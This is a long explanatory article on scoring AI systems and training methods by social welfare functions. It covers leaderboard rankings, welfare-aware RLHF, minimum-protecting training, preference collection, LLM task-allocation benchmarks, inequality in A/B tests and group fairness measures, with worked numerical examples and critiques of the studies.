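The method also adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. If older Black Democrats had a preference not shared by older people, Black people or Democrats in general, the formula would miss it. Estimating every combination in the American data would mean dividing participants into 36 groups. The study did not adjust for gender, education or income. All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter. They have released the data, so others can check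 the results.

### From groups to individuals

People in the same demographic group can still want different models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) examines votes from Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The overall ranking gave the winning model at least a 70 percent chance in only 10.3 percent of votes. The paper attributes this largely to differences between users, but votes between similar models would also be hard to predict even if everyone had the same tastes.

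In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They measured how closely each ranking matched the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

| Rating method | Average correlation with the overall ranking | 95% interval |
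|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |

Elo, a rating system from chess, adjusts a rating slightly after each contest, whereas the Bradley-Terry method fits all the contests at once. The Bradley-Terry result seems to show that a typical user can learn almost nothing from the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues take this view and suggest that Elo hides individual differences by smoothing them out.

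A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that each person cast too few votes. Users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models. With one vote per prompt, spread evenly, each model would appear in about six of a user's contests. A model that the user would prefer 60 percent of the time would have a 46 percent chance of winning half or fewer of its contests. With so little data, a Bradley-Terry fit can also give extreme scores to a model that happens to win or lose every time. Individual rankings could therefore look unrelated to the overall ranking even if people's tastes were fairly similar.

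Some evidence suggests real differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a model to predict each person's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. Its error was 35 percent lower for Elo and 12 percent lower for Bradley-Terry than the error from predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they tested it on only 18 people and chose the model's design using those same people, so the improvement is probably overstated. A more direct test would divide each person's votes in half, calculate a ranking from each half, and check whether the two rankings match each other better than they match the overall ranking.

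The 115 users were also unusual, making up less than 1 percent of the 13,383 people in the dataset. Heavy users may have more settled preferences than people who vote once or twice, or they may be testing the models on unusual tasks. Most of the others cast too few votes for an individual ranking, so their utilities can enter a welfare score only through assumptions about which other people they resemble.

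## What has welfare scoring found about training methods and products?

Researchers need enough choices from each person to estimate what that person wants before they can score a trained model by its effect on them. The Community Alignment dataset contains over 200,000 comparisons of language-model answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues used it to compare several ways of training a model, including only the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons.

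### A welfare score for each person

The researchers calculated the scores in three steps:

1. They used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then reduced the list to 15 qualities that people can interpret.
2. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. This gave each person 15 weights, one for how much they value each quality.
3. From these weights and the model's chance of giving each answer, they calculated the person's average welfare relative to a coin toss, which scores zero.

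Fifteen numbers then summarise a model's effect on everybody. Each number is how much more of one quality the model delivers than a coin toss would. Multiplying these numbers by a person's weights and adding the results gives that person's welfare. Because welfare is a weighted sum, the researchers could calculate exactly which model has the highest average welfare, with or without a floor.

Treating A and C from the three-system example as two answers to one question shows how the training methods differ. Each of the 60 prefers A by 4 points, so a model that always gives A scores 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 for each of them. Each of the 30 prefers C by 1 point, and each of the 10 prefers it by 4.

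| Training method | Chance of giving A | Each of the 60 | Each of the 30 | Each of the 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 2.00 | −0.50 | −2.00 | 0.85 |
| Highest average with a floor of −1 | 75% | 1.00 | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67% | 0.69 | −0.17 | −0.69 | 0.29 |
| Random dictator | 60% | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.17 |

A *random dictator* rule draws one person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF does nearly the same thing if people ask the finished model the same questions that annotators saw. It has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a random annotator and giving the answer they pick, even if they pick it by mistake. In the example, the 30 prefer C only weakly, so they pick A 27 percent of the time, which makes A more likely under RLHF than under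 the random dictator.

The result assumes that the trained model gives each answer about as often as annotators chose it. If a developer instead trained the model to give only the higher-scoring answer, it would always give A here, and the 10 would do as badly as under the method that maximises the average.

One clear advantage of the random dictator is that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Under RLHF, people can gain by exaggerating. If the 30 always picked C, the chance of A would fall from 67 to 59 percent, and their score would rise from −0.17 to −0.09.

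In this example, the floor halves the average gain to protect a tenth of the population. Raising the floor by one more point would lower average welfare by another 0.425 points. The researchers prove that this rate always equals the extra welfare weight that the floor gives to the people it protects. Here the weight of the 10 people rises from 0.1 to 0.525, where the gains and losses from answer A balance exactly. With more questions, the model could protect the 10 with a smaller loss of average welfare by giving the answers they prefer on questions that matter a lot to them and little to other people.

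### What happened to the 2,387 people

The random dictator left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, as did the highest-average model and ordinary RLHF. Its average was 26.0 percent below the highest possible average, but it had the smallest differences between people when the researchers assumed that people nearly always pick the answer they prefer.

The researchers then tried three floors. No one fell below the floor in any of the three models, but average welfare dropped further as the floor came closer to zero. A few people accounted for most of this drop. Removing one of them from the data let the model move back towards the highest average, and everyone else gained. The pattern was similar with a floor that let each person lose at most 5 percent of their largest possible gain.

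Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these people as making everyone else worse off, which takes the model without a floor as the baseline. If the baseline is the model with a floor, removing the floor makes everyone else better off and these people worse off. The calculation measures the size of the conflict but doesn't determine who has the better claim.

The researchers repeated the comparison on three other sets of choices. The table shows how much average welfare the random dictator lost, and the average share of people on the majority side of each comparison.

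| What people chose between | Average majority | Average welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients who need a kidney | 83.0% | 15.7% |
| Two answers from a language model | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food | 76.0% | 31.0% |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 70.5% | 41.8% |

The random dictator lost less when people agreed more, as we would expect. In theory, the loss has no limit. It is largest when a small group with a very strong preference faces a large majority with a weak opposing preference, because the method doesn't account for how strong preferences are. That did not happen in these data. In the kidney and food data, people mostly valued the same things and differed over how much. But four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and the food data came from only 19 people.

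### How far to trust the individual scores

All of these results depend on the assumption that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen qualities. On choices the researchers had held back, this model predicted people's picks correctly 74.5 percent of the time for language-model answers but only 60.1 percent for trolley problems, where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers don't claim that 15 qualities are enough.

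They also fitted a more flexible model, in which the value of a quality can rise faster or level off as an answer has more of it. This model predicted the kidney choices slightly better but did worse on food and trolley problems, where there were too few choices per person to fit it well. The evidence was mixed for language-model answers. If the flexible model were correct, using the simpler model to choose a system would lose at most 4.0 percent of average welfare on any dataset, so conclusions about the average seem fairly safe.

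Conclusions about particular people are less secure. For language-model answers, individuals' scores from the two models correlated at 0.79. The researchers also split everyone's choices into two random halves and used each half to calculate how much each person's presence in the data affected every other person. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.39, and at 0.08 for trolley problems. A floor depends on the lowest scores, and with an average of 57 comparisons per person, some of those scores are probably errors. A developer could therefore lower average welfare to protect people who only appear to be harmed.

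The scale is also a problem because the fitting method treats people who choose consistently as having strong preferences. Someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly will seem nearly indifferent, so they will have less influence on the average and seem to lose little when the model ignores them.

### Training for the minimum

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to help the worst-served group. Their method trains a separate reward model for each group. At each step of training the language model, it adjusts the model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

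Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object that this approach ignores useful information in the other groups' rewards. They propose a weighted average that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. With their settings, a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method reverts to a plain average.

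They tested it on survey questions, with countries as the groups in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. In one task, a small language model predicted how a group's answers would be spread across the options, and its score for that group, from 0 to 1, measured how close the prediction was. On the international questions, the adaptive method had both the highest average and the highest minimum for all three models tested. For Gemma 2, the average was 0.861 and the minimum 0.843. Training directly on the minimum produced a lower minimum and a lower average than the adaptive method did.

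A welfare function can therefore be a good way to judge a model but a poor target for training it. In Bakker and colleagues' experiment with consensus statements, choosing by the average similarly gave a higher minimum than choosing by the minimum did. The adaptive method's advantage was less consistent on the American questions. With the smallest model, training on the minimum gave a higher average than the adaptive method (0.823 against 0.780). When the task was to rank the options, training Llama 3.2 on the minimum gave a slightly higher minimum (0.294 against 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

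The utilities in these tests also don't directly measure welfare. Another model predicted each group's answers, and the researchers treated its predictions as the truth. A high score means that the language model can reproduce a group's opinions, not that it is useful to the group's members.

### When users are hard to train for

Some people do badly because training fails, even when they don't have to compromise with anyone else. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this problem with simulated robots. Each scripted user wanted a robot to move in a certain way, such as at a particular speed, and their utility ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the robot matched that preference. Each user could have a different trained policy, so no compromise was needed.

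Their method, CurriPO, starts with users whose wishes are easy to satisfy. It keeps every policy it trains and uses the most promising one as the starting point for a user who is harder to satisfy. At the end, each user gets the policy that their reward model scores highest. The table gives results for 100 users with different preferred speeds.

| Training method | Average | Nash welfare | Minimum |
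|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training on each user's reward model | 0.352 | 0.196 | 0.001 |
| Inverse preference learning, which needs no separate reward model | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| CurriPO | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.235 |

The ranking of the first two methods depends on the welfare function. Separate training has the higher average, but it leaves at least one user with almost nothing, so inverse preference learning does better on Nash welfare and the minimum. CurriPO has the highest score in all three columns. Across 16 combinations of robot task, number of users and quality of feedback, it had the highest average and Nash welfare every time and the highest minimum 15 times.

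The worst-served users wanted the robot to move fast. In a test with 12 users, the one who wanted the highest speed had a utility of 0.001 under separate training, and increasing training from 400,000 to 3.2 million steps made no difference. CurriPO raised that user's utility to 0.445, but only to 0.128 when it trained on the intermediate users in shuffled order.

These users did badly even though their reward models were at least 90 percent accurate on new comparisons, so better data about what people want would not have been enough to help them. Kim and Choi tested neither language models nor real people, so it is unknown whether the same happens with language models.

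### Deciding whose feedback to collect

A developer can also use a welfare function before training to decide how to spend a limited budget for human feedback. Ding and colleagues call their version Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. They measure a person's utility by how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences. A small language model first predicts every person's choices, and human answers then replace some of the predictions.

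The method has to find the predictions most in need of replacement without knowing the right answers. It uses three larger language models to estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be. The value of asking a person a question is then roughly

estimated error removed × the person's welfare weight × extra weight for low utility

The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's estimated utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the highest possible estimated welfare for the budget.

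The table shows the accuracy of the data for one set of simulated people, with human answers to 20 percent of the questions. The priority group is a random tenth of the people, and the researchers doubled their weight in one version.

| How the researchers chose the questions | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
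| Highest estimated average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Priority group doubled, inequality aversion of 6 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Finding the likely errors improved results far more than changing the welfare function did. The method improved on random choice by about five points for everyone and by more for the lowest tenth, even when it maximised only the average. With equal welfare weights, raising inequality aversion from 0 to 6 improved the result for the lowest tenth by at most 0.29 points on any of the four main datasets.

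One reason is that utilities already differed little, and the researchers add 0.5 to each, which makes the proportional differences smaller still. Even with an inequality aversion of 6, a person at 77.1 gets only about 25 percent more weight than one at 81.9.

Inequality aversion mattered more when the method also favoured the priority group. Doubling that group's weight without inequality aversion raised its score by 9 to 10 points, but the method used over a third of the question budget on a tenth of the people. An inequality aversion of 6 shifted some questions back to others and raised the score of the lowest-scoring tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Here the welfare function mainly limited the priority that the researchers had set.

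The differences shrank again once the researchers trained a language model on the data. They tried four combinations of priority and inequality aversion on two of the datasets. Across the combinations, the trained models' accuracy at predicting the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points, whether measured for everyone, the lowest tenth or the priority group. The gain over choosing questions at random was at least 0.37 points. A developer with a similar population would do better to improve the estimates of error than to debate the value of inequality aversion.

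These training experiments used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, and the researchers simulated collecting feedback by revealing hidden labels. They also asked 13 human raters to compare the trained models' answers. On average, the raters rated answers from welfare-aware training above those from random choice, and about level with those from a model trained entirely on the correct labels. But they judged whether an answer would suit somebody else's profile, and in only 96 selected cases.

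### Language models as managers

When a language model decides who gets what, researchers can score its decisions by their effect on a group. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to act as a manager handing out questions to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models of varying ability, and the researchers treated each question as a benefit to the worker who received it, like a day of paid work.

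The benchmark has 63 cases of 50 questions each. The manager chooses a worker for a question, learns whether the answer was right, and may reassign the question if it was wrong. The researchers chose the questions so that the same workers would tend to do well throughout a case. Giving those workers the questions brings the highest return, measured as correct answers relative to the cost of producing them, but it leaves few for the others. The final score multiplies the return by 1 minus the Gini index of how many questions each worker received.

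The researchers also tested simple rules that involve no language model.

| Manager | 1 − Gini index | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the worker with the fewest questions so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the workers with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
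| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring language model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two of the simple rules beat all 20 language models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian preference, putting the group's output ahead of equality. The returns don't fit that explanation well, because a manager aiming only for output could have reached 122 by following a simple rule, and no language model got above 70. Many of the models distributed the work unequally without achieving high returns, which looks more like poor management than a moral view. The models also saw only the three most recent rounds of their history, which may have put them at a disadvantage against rules that track running totals.

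The score resembles the version of Gini welfare that multiplies average utility by 1 minus the Gini index, but that version computes both parts from the same utilities. Here the Gini index measures how unevenly questions were divided among the workers, and the return measures how cheaply they answered them. Workers gain nothing from the group's return, so the score combines their interests with those of whoever wants the answers. It may be a sensible way to judge a manager, but it doesn't measure the workers' welfare.

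The managers' behaviour was also easy to change. They distributed work less equally when the researchers limited the length of their responses, and more equally, but with a lower return, when the prompt included threats or temptations. A developer who wants a particular balance between return and equality would therefore need to test the model under the exact instructions it will be used with. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

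### Inequality in product tests

Companies usually test a product change with an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen users and compares the averages. This can miss a change in how benefits are spread. Suppose half the users of a website visit once a week and the other half visit nine times. With a new version, the first half visit twice and the second half eight times. The average is five visits either way. But at an inequality aversion of 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent rises from 4 visits to 4.5, and the Atkinson index, which is the fraction by which the equivalent falls short of the average, drops from 0.20 to 0.10.

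Many users of a real website don't visit at all in a given week. At an inequality aversion of 1 or more, a single user with no visits brings the equivalent down to 0 and the index up to 1, so the two versions would always tie. A company that counts visits therefore has to set inequality aversion below 1 or leave out inactive users, who may be the people it most needs to know about.

The company also needs to know whether the drop in the index could be due to chance. At an inequality aversion of 0.5, the index depends on the sample averages of visits and of their square roots. Statisticians can estimate its margin of error from the errors in those two averages and the correlation between those errors. With 1,000 users for each version, the 95 percent interval for the drop of 0.10 runs from about 0.09 to 0.11.

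In *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), Guillaume Saint-Jacques and colleagues described this use of the Atkinson index at LinkedIn and reported applying it to thousands of experiments. In 2022, Tomo Lazovich and colleagues used measures of income inequality to study how unevenly Twitter's recommendations distributed attention among its users.

Visits and attention are easy to count but measure utility poorly. Someone who finds a job quickly may stop visiting a careers website, and the index would score that person as badly served.

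## What if no single system serves everyone?

The three-system example has so far required all 100 people to share one system. If each group could use its favourite, the utilities would be 9, 7 and 6. The average would be 8.10, compared with 6.80 for A alone. Nash welfare would be 8.01, compared with 6.43 for B, and the minimum would be 6, compared with 5 for C. Nobody would be worse off than under A, B or C, so every welfare function in the example would score this arrangement higher than any single system.

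The conflict returns if the developer can afford to run only two systems. In the table, each person is assumed to use whichever of the two suits them better.

| Systems on offer | 60 people | 30 people | 10 people | Average | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.80 | 7.48 | 3 |
| A and C | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.50 | 7.25 | 5 |
| B and C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6 |

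Average and Nash welfare are both highest with A and B, which leaves the 10 without their favourite. Minimum welfare is highest with B and C, which leaves the 60 without theirs. A second system makes the disagreement less harmful, but somebody still has to decide whose favourite to drop.

### A shortlist that no large group would reject

Many people choose a model by trying the first few on a leaderboard. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) how this can fail a large minority. Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. In every contest, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60 percent of the votes, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f. The top three, a, b and c, are the three that 40 percent of users like least.

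The researchers also construct a more varied population that produces exactly the same results in every contest. Everybody's favourite in that population is a, b or c, so the same top three suits them all. No number of pooled votes can distinguish the two populations.

The proposed remedy is a condition called *local stability*. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the shortlist. With three models, the limit is a third. The shortlist of a, b and c fails in the divided population because 40 percent prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f would fix this. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, its top k models form a locally stable shortlist.

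In the three-system example, a shortlist of two fails local stability if more than half the people prefer the missing system to both. That rules out the pair B and C, since 60 people would rather have A. The other two pairs pass. Local stability protects groups according to their size, so the group of 10 has no guarantee until the shortlist has at least 11 systems. The condition also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it would treat the 10 the same way even if their utility without C were 0.

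Haghtalab and colleagues build a shortlist in rounds, each adding a few models that suit users poorly served by the earlier choices. The method needs several answers from each user, roughly in proportion to the length of the shortlist, and it uses earlier answers to choose which models to show next. Leaderboard operators therefore couldn't simply apply it to votes they have already collected.

The proven guarantee is weak. For a shortlist of k models, it allows the share of users who prefer an outside model to reach about 16/k instead of 1/k, so it is meaningless for shortlists of 16 or fewer. For a full ranking, the limit is at least four times higher, which makes the guarantee meaningless for the top 64 models.

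The method did much better in simulations. The researchers took 20 leading models from the Arena leaderboard and simulated users whose tastes clustered around 20 categories of prompt. When users within a cluster agreed closely, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variety within clusters it failed only for the top five, and with the most variety it passed. The new rankings passed at every length. The researchers built these users from category averages, so the result shows that the problem could arise on a real leaderboard but doesn't show how many real users it affects.

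### A few models for most users

A developer could also look for the smallest set of models that serves most people well. Kim and colleagues' portfolios contained a good policy for every level of inequality aversion. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* instead looks for a portfolio in which nearly every user has a suitable option. Because Arena's public data do not identify voters, the paper treats each vote as a separate user.

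The paper starts with 389 Bradley-Terry rankings, fitted to votes grouped by language, language family and task. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning model a high enough chance of winning. One simple method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered over 96 percent of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21 percent at the same threshold.

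The result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that nearly all users fall into one of five clusters of preferences. If the gaps between models were large, a ranking and its exact reverse could together cover every vote, even if people voted at random, because one of the two must favour whichever model won. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings.

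When the researchers grouped votes by language, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about a hundred times larger than in the overall ranking. Each language group's ranking also predicted that group's votes with more confidence. Grok 4, third overall, came 52nd in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Grouping votes by task alone made little difference.

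Some of this spread probably comes from small samples. The researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, which is about two appearances for each of the 52 models. Random groups of votes produced much smaller spreads, which suggests that language matters, but a particular model's position in a language with few votes could easily be due to chance.

Because users need a model to use rather than a ranking, the paper also selects portfolios of models. A model covers a vote if it has an estimated chance of at least 80 percent of being as good as the model that won that vote. Six models chosen by one method covered 61 percent of votes, and six chosen by another covered 39 percent. The top six in the overall ranking covered only 21 percent, partly because several were versions of the same model and added little to each other's coverage.

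These figures are not fully comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in two of the lists, but alone it covers 16 percent of votes in one and 11 percent in the other. The coverage figures also depend on guesses about how voters would have rated models they never saw. A varied set probably serves more people than the top of a single ranking, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Mixing models to protect the worst-served group

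In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a mix of models instead of a list. A *maximal lottery* gives each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training, so the maximal lottery also always picks A in the three-system example.

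A *robust* lottery allows for changes in the balance of users. The method divides the votes into groups and lets a chosen fraction of the total weight move between them. It finds the mix with the highest guaranteed win rate against any rival, however that weight moves. If no weight can move, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. If all of it can move, the method maximises the win rate in the worst-served group. That rate cannot exceed 50 percent, because a rival could use the same mix.

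If up to 10 percent of the weight could move between groups in the three-system example, A would still win or tie every contest, so the robust lottery would still always draw A. If all of it could move, the lottery would draw each system a third of the time. In each group, the hardest system to beat is the group's favourite. The lottery ties with that favourite when it draws it and loses otherwise. A tie counts as half a win, so the lottery's win rate is half the chance of drawing the favourite. Equal chances give every group a win rate of about 17 percent, whereas always using A would give the groups of 30 and 10 a win rate of zero.

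A higher win rate doesn't always mean higher welfare. Under the equal mix, the three groups have expected utilities of 7.0, 5.3 and 3.7, and the average falls to 6.17, below both A and B. The 10 do better than under A or B, but C would give everybody at least 5. The lottery depends only on how often people get an answer they prefer, so the fact that everyone finds C tolerable doesn't affect it.

For real votes, the researchers grouped Arena's data by the language of the prompt. They drew two different groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn, and measured how often the groups disagreed about which of two models was better. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the two groups disagreed 42 to 47 percent of the time, usually because voters writing in English preferred one model and voters writing in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred the other. For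 example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking among voters writing in languages other than English, although the Claude model was stronger overall.

Those five pairs are the most divisive, and the measure counts a reversal from 51 to 49 percent the same as one from 80 to 20. But the results support the finding that language matters, and the researchers tested the lotteries on votes held back from the fitting. As they allowed more weight to move, the worst-served group's win rate rose and the best-served group's fell modestly. The ordinary lottery always drew Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

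With this method, adding weaker copies of a model doesn't change the probability of drawing any other model, so a company can't crowd out its rivals by releasing many versions. A developer can also limit the average running cost. But drawing a model at random for each user wastes information if the developer knows the user's language. The mix may be more useful as a shortlist of models to offer.

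### Comparing each group with its own best

Taking the minimum compares groups with each other. Another approach measures how far each group falls short of the best utility it could have had. The table shows this shortfall for the three-system example, in points and as the ratio of the group's best utility to its actual utility.

| Shortfall from the group's own best | System A | System B | System C |
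|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 people | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 people | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall in points | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest ratio | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

B has the smallest shortfall in points, because no group loses more than 3. C has the smallest ratio, because every group gets more than half of its best, while under B the 10 get exactly half of theirs.

The two versions also need different information. Shortfalls in points require everyone's scores to be in the same unit. If we multiplied the 10 people's scores by ten, C would have the smallest shortfall instead of B. That wouldn't change the ratios, but ratios require a meaningful zero. If we added 20 to everyone's scores, B would have the smallest ratio instead of C.

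A group's shortfall is measured against the best system available to it, so adding a system can change the ranking even if nobody would choose that system for the whole population. Suppose a developer released a system with a utility of 12 for the 60 and 0 for everyone else. The shortfall of the 60 under B would grow from 2 to 5, and A would then have the smallest maximum shortfall in points. Withdrawing a system can also hide a low score. Without C, the best utility available to the 10 would be 3, so B would have no shortfall for them even though it serves them badly. The minimum utility would still show the low score.

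*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* measures a training method's distortion ratio separately for each group. The paper's method trains one system that can give different groups different answers. A user may belong to several groups, such as beginners, parents and Spanish speakers, so a developer can't simply train on each group separately. Treating every combination as its own group would quickly leave too little data for each, since ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations.

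The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it adjusts the mixes for that user's groups. A mix gains weight in the blend if the comparisons suggest that the group's members would prefer it to what they currently get. The finished system averages the blends from every round of training.

The paper proves that, with enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The guarantee approaches 100 percent of that benchmark when a group's members share a favourite answer that the system is free to give. One comparison per user is enough, but the developer needs more users in total to cover small groups. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 10 percent of the population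 as for one that makes up 60 percent would take about six times as many users.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of ratings. In one, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the other, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, in the role of various people. The researchers used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as it would have under its own best mix.

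| Method | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, with one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The worst-served group of coffee drinkers got about 93 percent of its best under the groupwise method and 78 percent under Nash learning. But handing out the four coffees at random gave it 89 percent, so most of the advantage over Nash learning came from not giving everyone the majority's favourites. Random choice did much worse with the explanations, two of which were wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the ratings. They also required every mix to stay fairly close to equal chances, so larger differences are possible where a system has more freedom.

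### How far personalisation can go

Personalisation takes this idea further by adapting a system to each person. In an example from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any fixed mix of the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5, while a system that can match the answer to each user's tastes can reach 1. Chat products with accounts already hold some of the necessary information, such as a user's settings, instructions and past conversations.

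For many conflicts, the best answer is personalisation, which gives different people different systems. If some people want short replies and others want long ones, there is no need to use a welfare function to choose between them. But the product has to identify what each person wants. Suppose it guesses each user's group correctly 80 percent of the time in the three-system example, and otherwise gives them one of the other two systems at random. The average is 7.52, well above A's 6.80. However, the 60 who prefer A now average 8.4 instead of the 9 they would get if everyone used A. Imperfect personalisation therefore isn't a Pareto improvement on giving everyone the majority's favourite. Letting people choose for themselves would avoid wrong guesses, but would take them some time and effort.

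Each extra version also costs money to build, test and maintain. In the example, adding B to A raises average utility by 1 point, and adding C raises it by another 0.3. If running an extra system cost the equivalent of 0.5 points per person, a developer maximising the average would add B but not C. The group of 10 would again go without its favourite because it is small. Changing tone or length costs much less than building a separate model, so personalisation is most likely to reach small groups when a setting can meet their needs.

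Personalisation could also narrow what people see. If a system infers from a few early choices that somebody wants A, it may never show them B, and their later choices will seem to confirm the guess. For news or political questions, people might get what they prefer while missing facts or arguments they would have valued. A satisfaction score wouldn't reveal the loss, because people can't rate an answer they never saw. Occasionally offering an alternative would help, much as a little randomness helped the minority in the study of tools that shorten lists of options.

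Some decisions can't be personalised because they affect other people. A user may want a system to help with something that would harm somebody else, and giving each user the rules they prefer would ignore the person harmed. Similarly, a government could let each person claiming state benefits choose between a quick decision by an AI program and a slower one by a public servant, but it can't let each person choose who qualifies or how much public money to spend on correcting wrongful rejections. Those rules must be the same for everyone, so the government still has to weigh the claimants' losses against other people's gains.

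## Should AI systems be scored by aggregate welfare at all?

A government that sets one rule for every benefit claim has to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains, but it can do this without combining scores. It could require equal error rates for different groups, treat some rights as absolute, or look for rules that everyone affected could accept.

### The case for welfare scoring

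Developers already favour some people over others, and a welfare function makes it easier to see whom. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a model of limited capacity can't be right about everyone, so whoever chooses the model also chooses who gets the correct predictions. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 point to each of 80 patients with minor complaints and 10 points to each of 20 seriously ill patients. A model that is right about all 80 and half of the 20 has an accuracy of 90 percent and provides 180 points of benefit. Another model, right about 65 of the 80 and all of the 20, provides 265 points, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it because its accuracy is 85 percent.

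A welfare score also raises the question of whose goals a system serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model keeps people on a social network for as long as possible and also makes them more politically polarised. If the operator wanted only engagement, the model is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit use a welfare function as the benchmark for ideal social alignment, but they consider this ideal unattainable in practice because it assumes society has a complete ranking of all options.

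Welfare scoring also requires finding out how each person fares. In the three-system example, a vote would show only that 40 of the 100 people didn't choose A. To calculate even the plain average, a developer has to learn that A leaves 10 of those people with a utility of 2. If the developer publishes the utility profile, critics can recalculate the result with their own weights, which they can't do with a training recipe whose weights nobody wrote down.

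### Welfare and equal treatment

Much research on fairness in AI compares statistics between groups instead of measuring welfare. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, examine three of these *parity measures* for systems that select people for something, such as a loan:

- *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group.
- *Equalised odds*, in the sense they use, requires the same approval rate among the qualified people in each group.
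- *Predictive rate parity* requires that the same share of approved people be qualified in each group.

These measures can conflict. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from a larger group, 130 of them qualified, and 100 from a smaller group, 50 of them qualified. The table compares two ways of approving 180 of these applicants, with the larger group's figure first.

| | Approve exactly the qualified | Approve 60% of each group, qualified people first |
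|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 65% and 50% | 60% and 60% |
| Approval rate among the qualified | 100% and 100% | 92% and 100% |
| Share of approved people who are qualified | 100% and 100% | 100% and 83% |

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because it did not satisfy equalised odds, and its developer, Northpointe, defended it because it satisfied predictive rate parity. Chen and colleagues suggest settling such disputes by asking which measure, if any, leads to the highest welfare.

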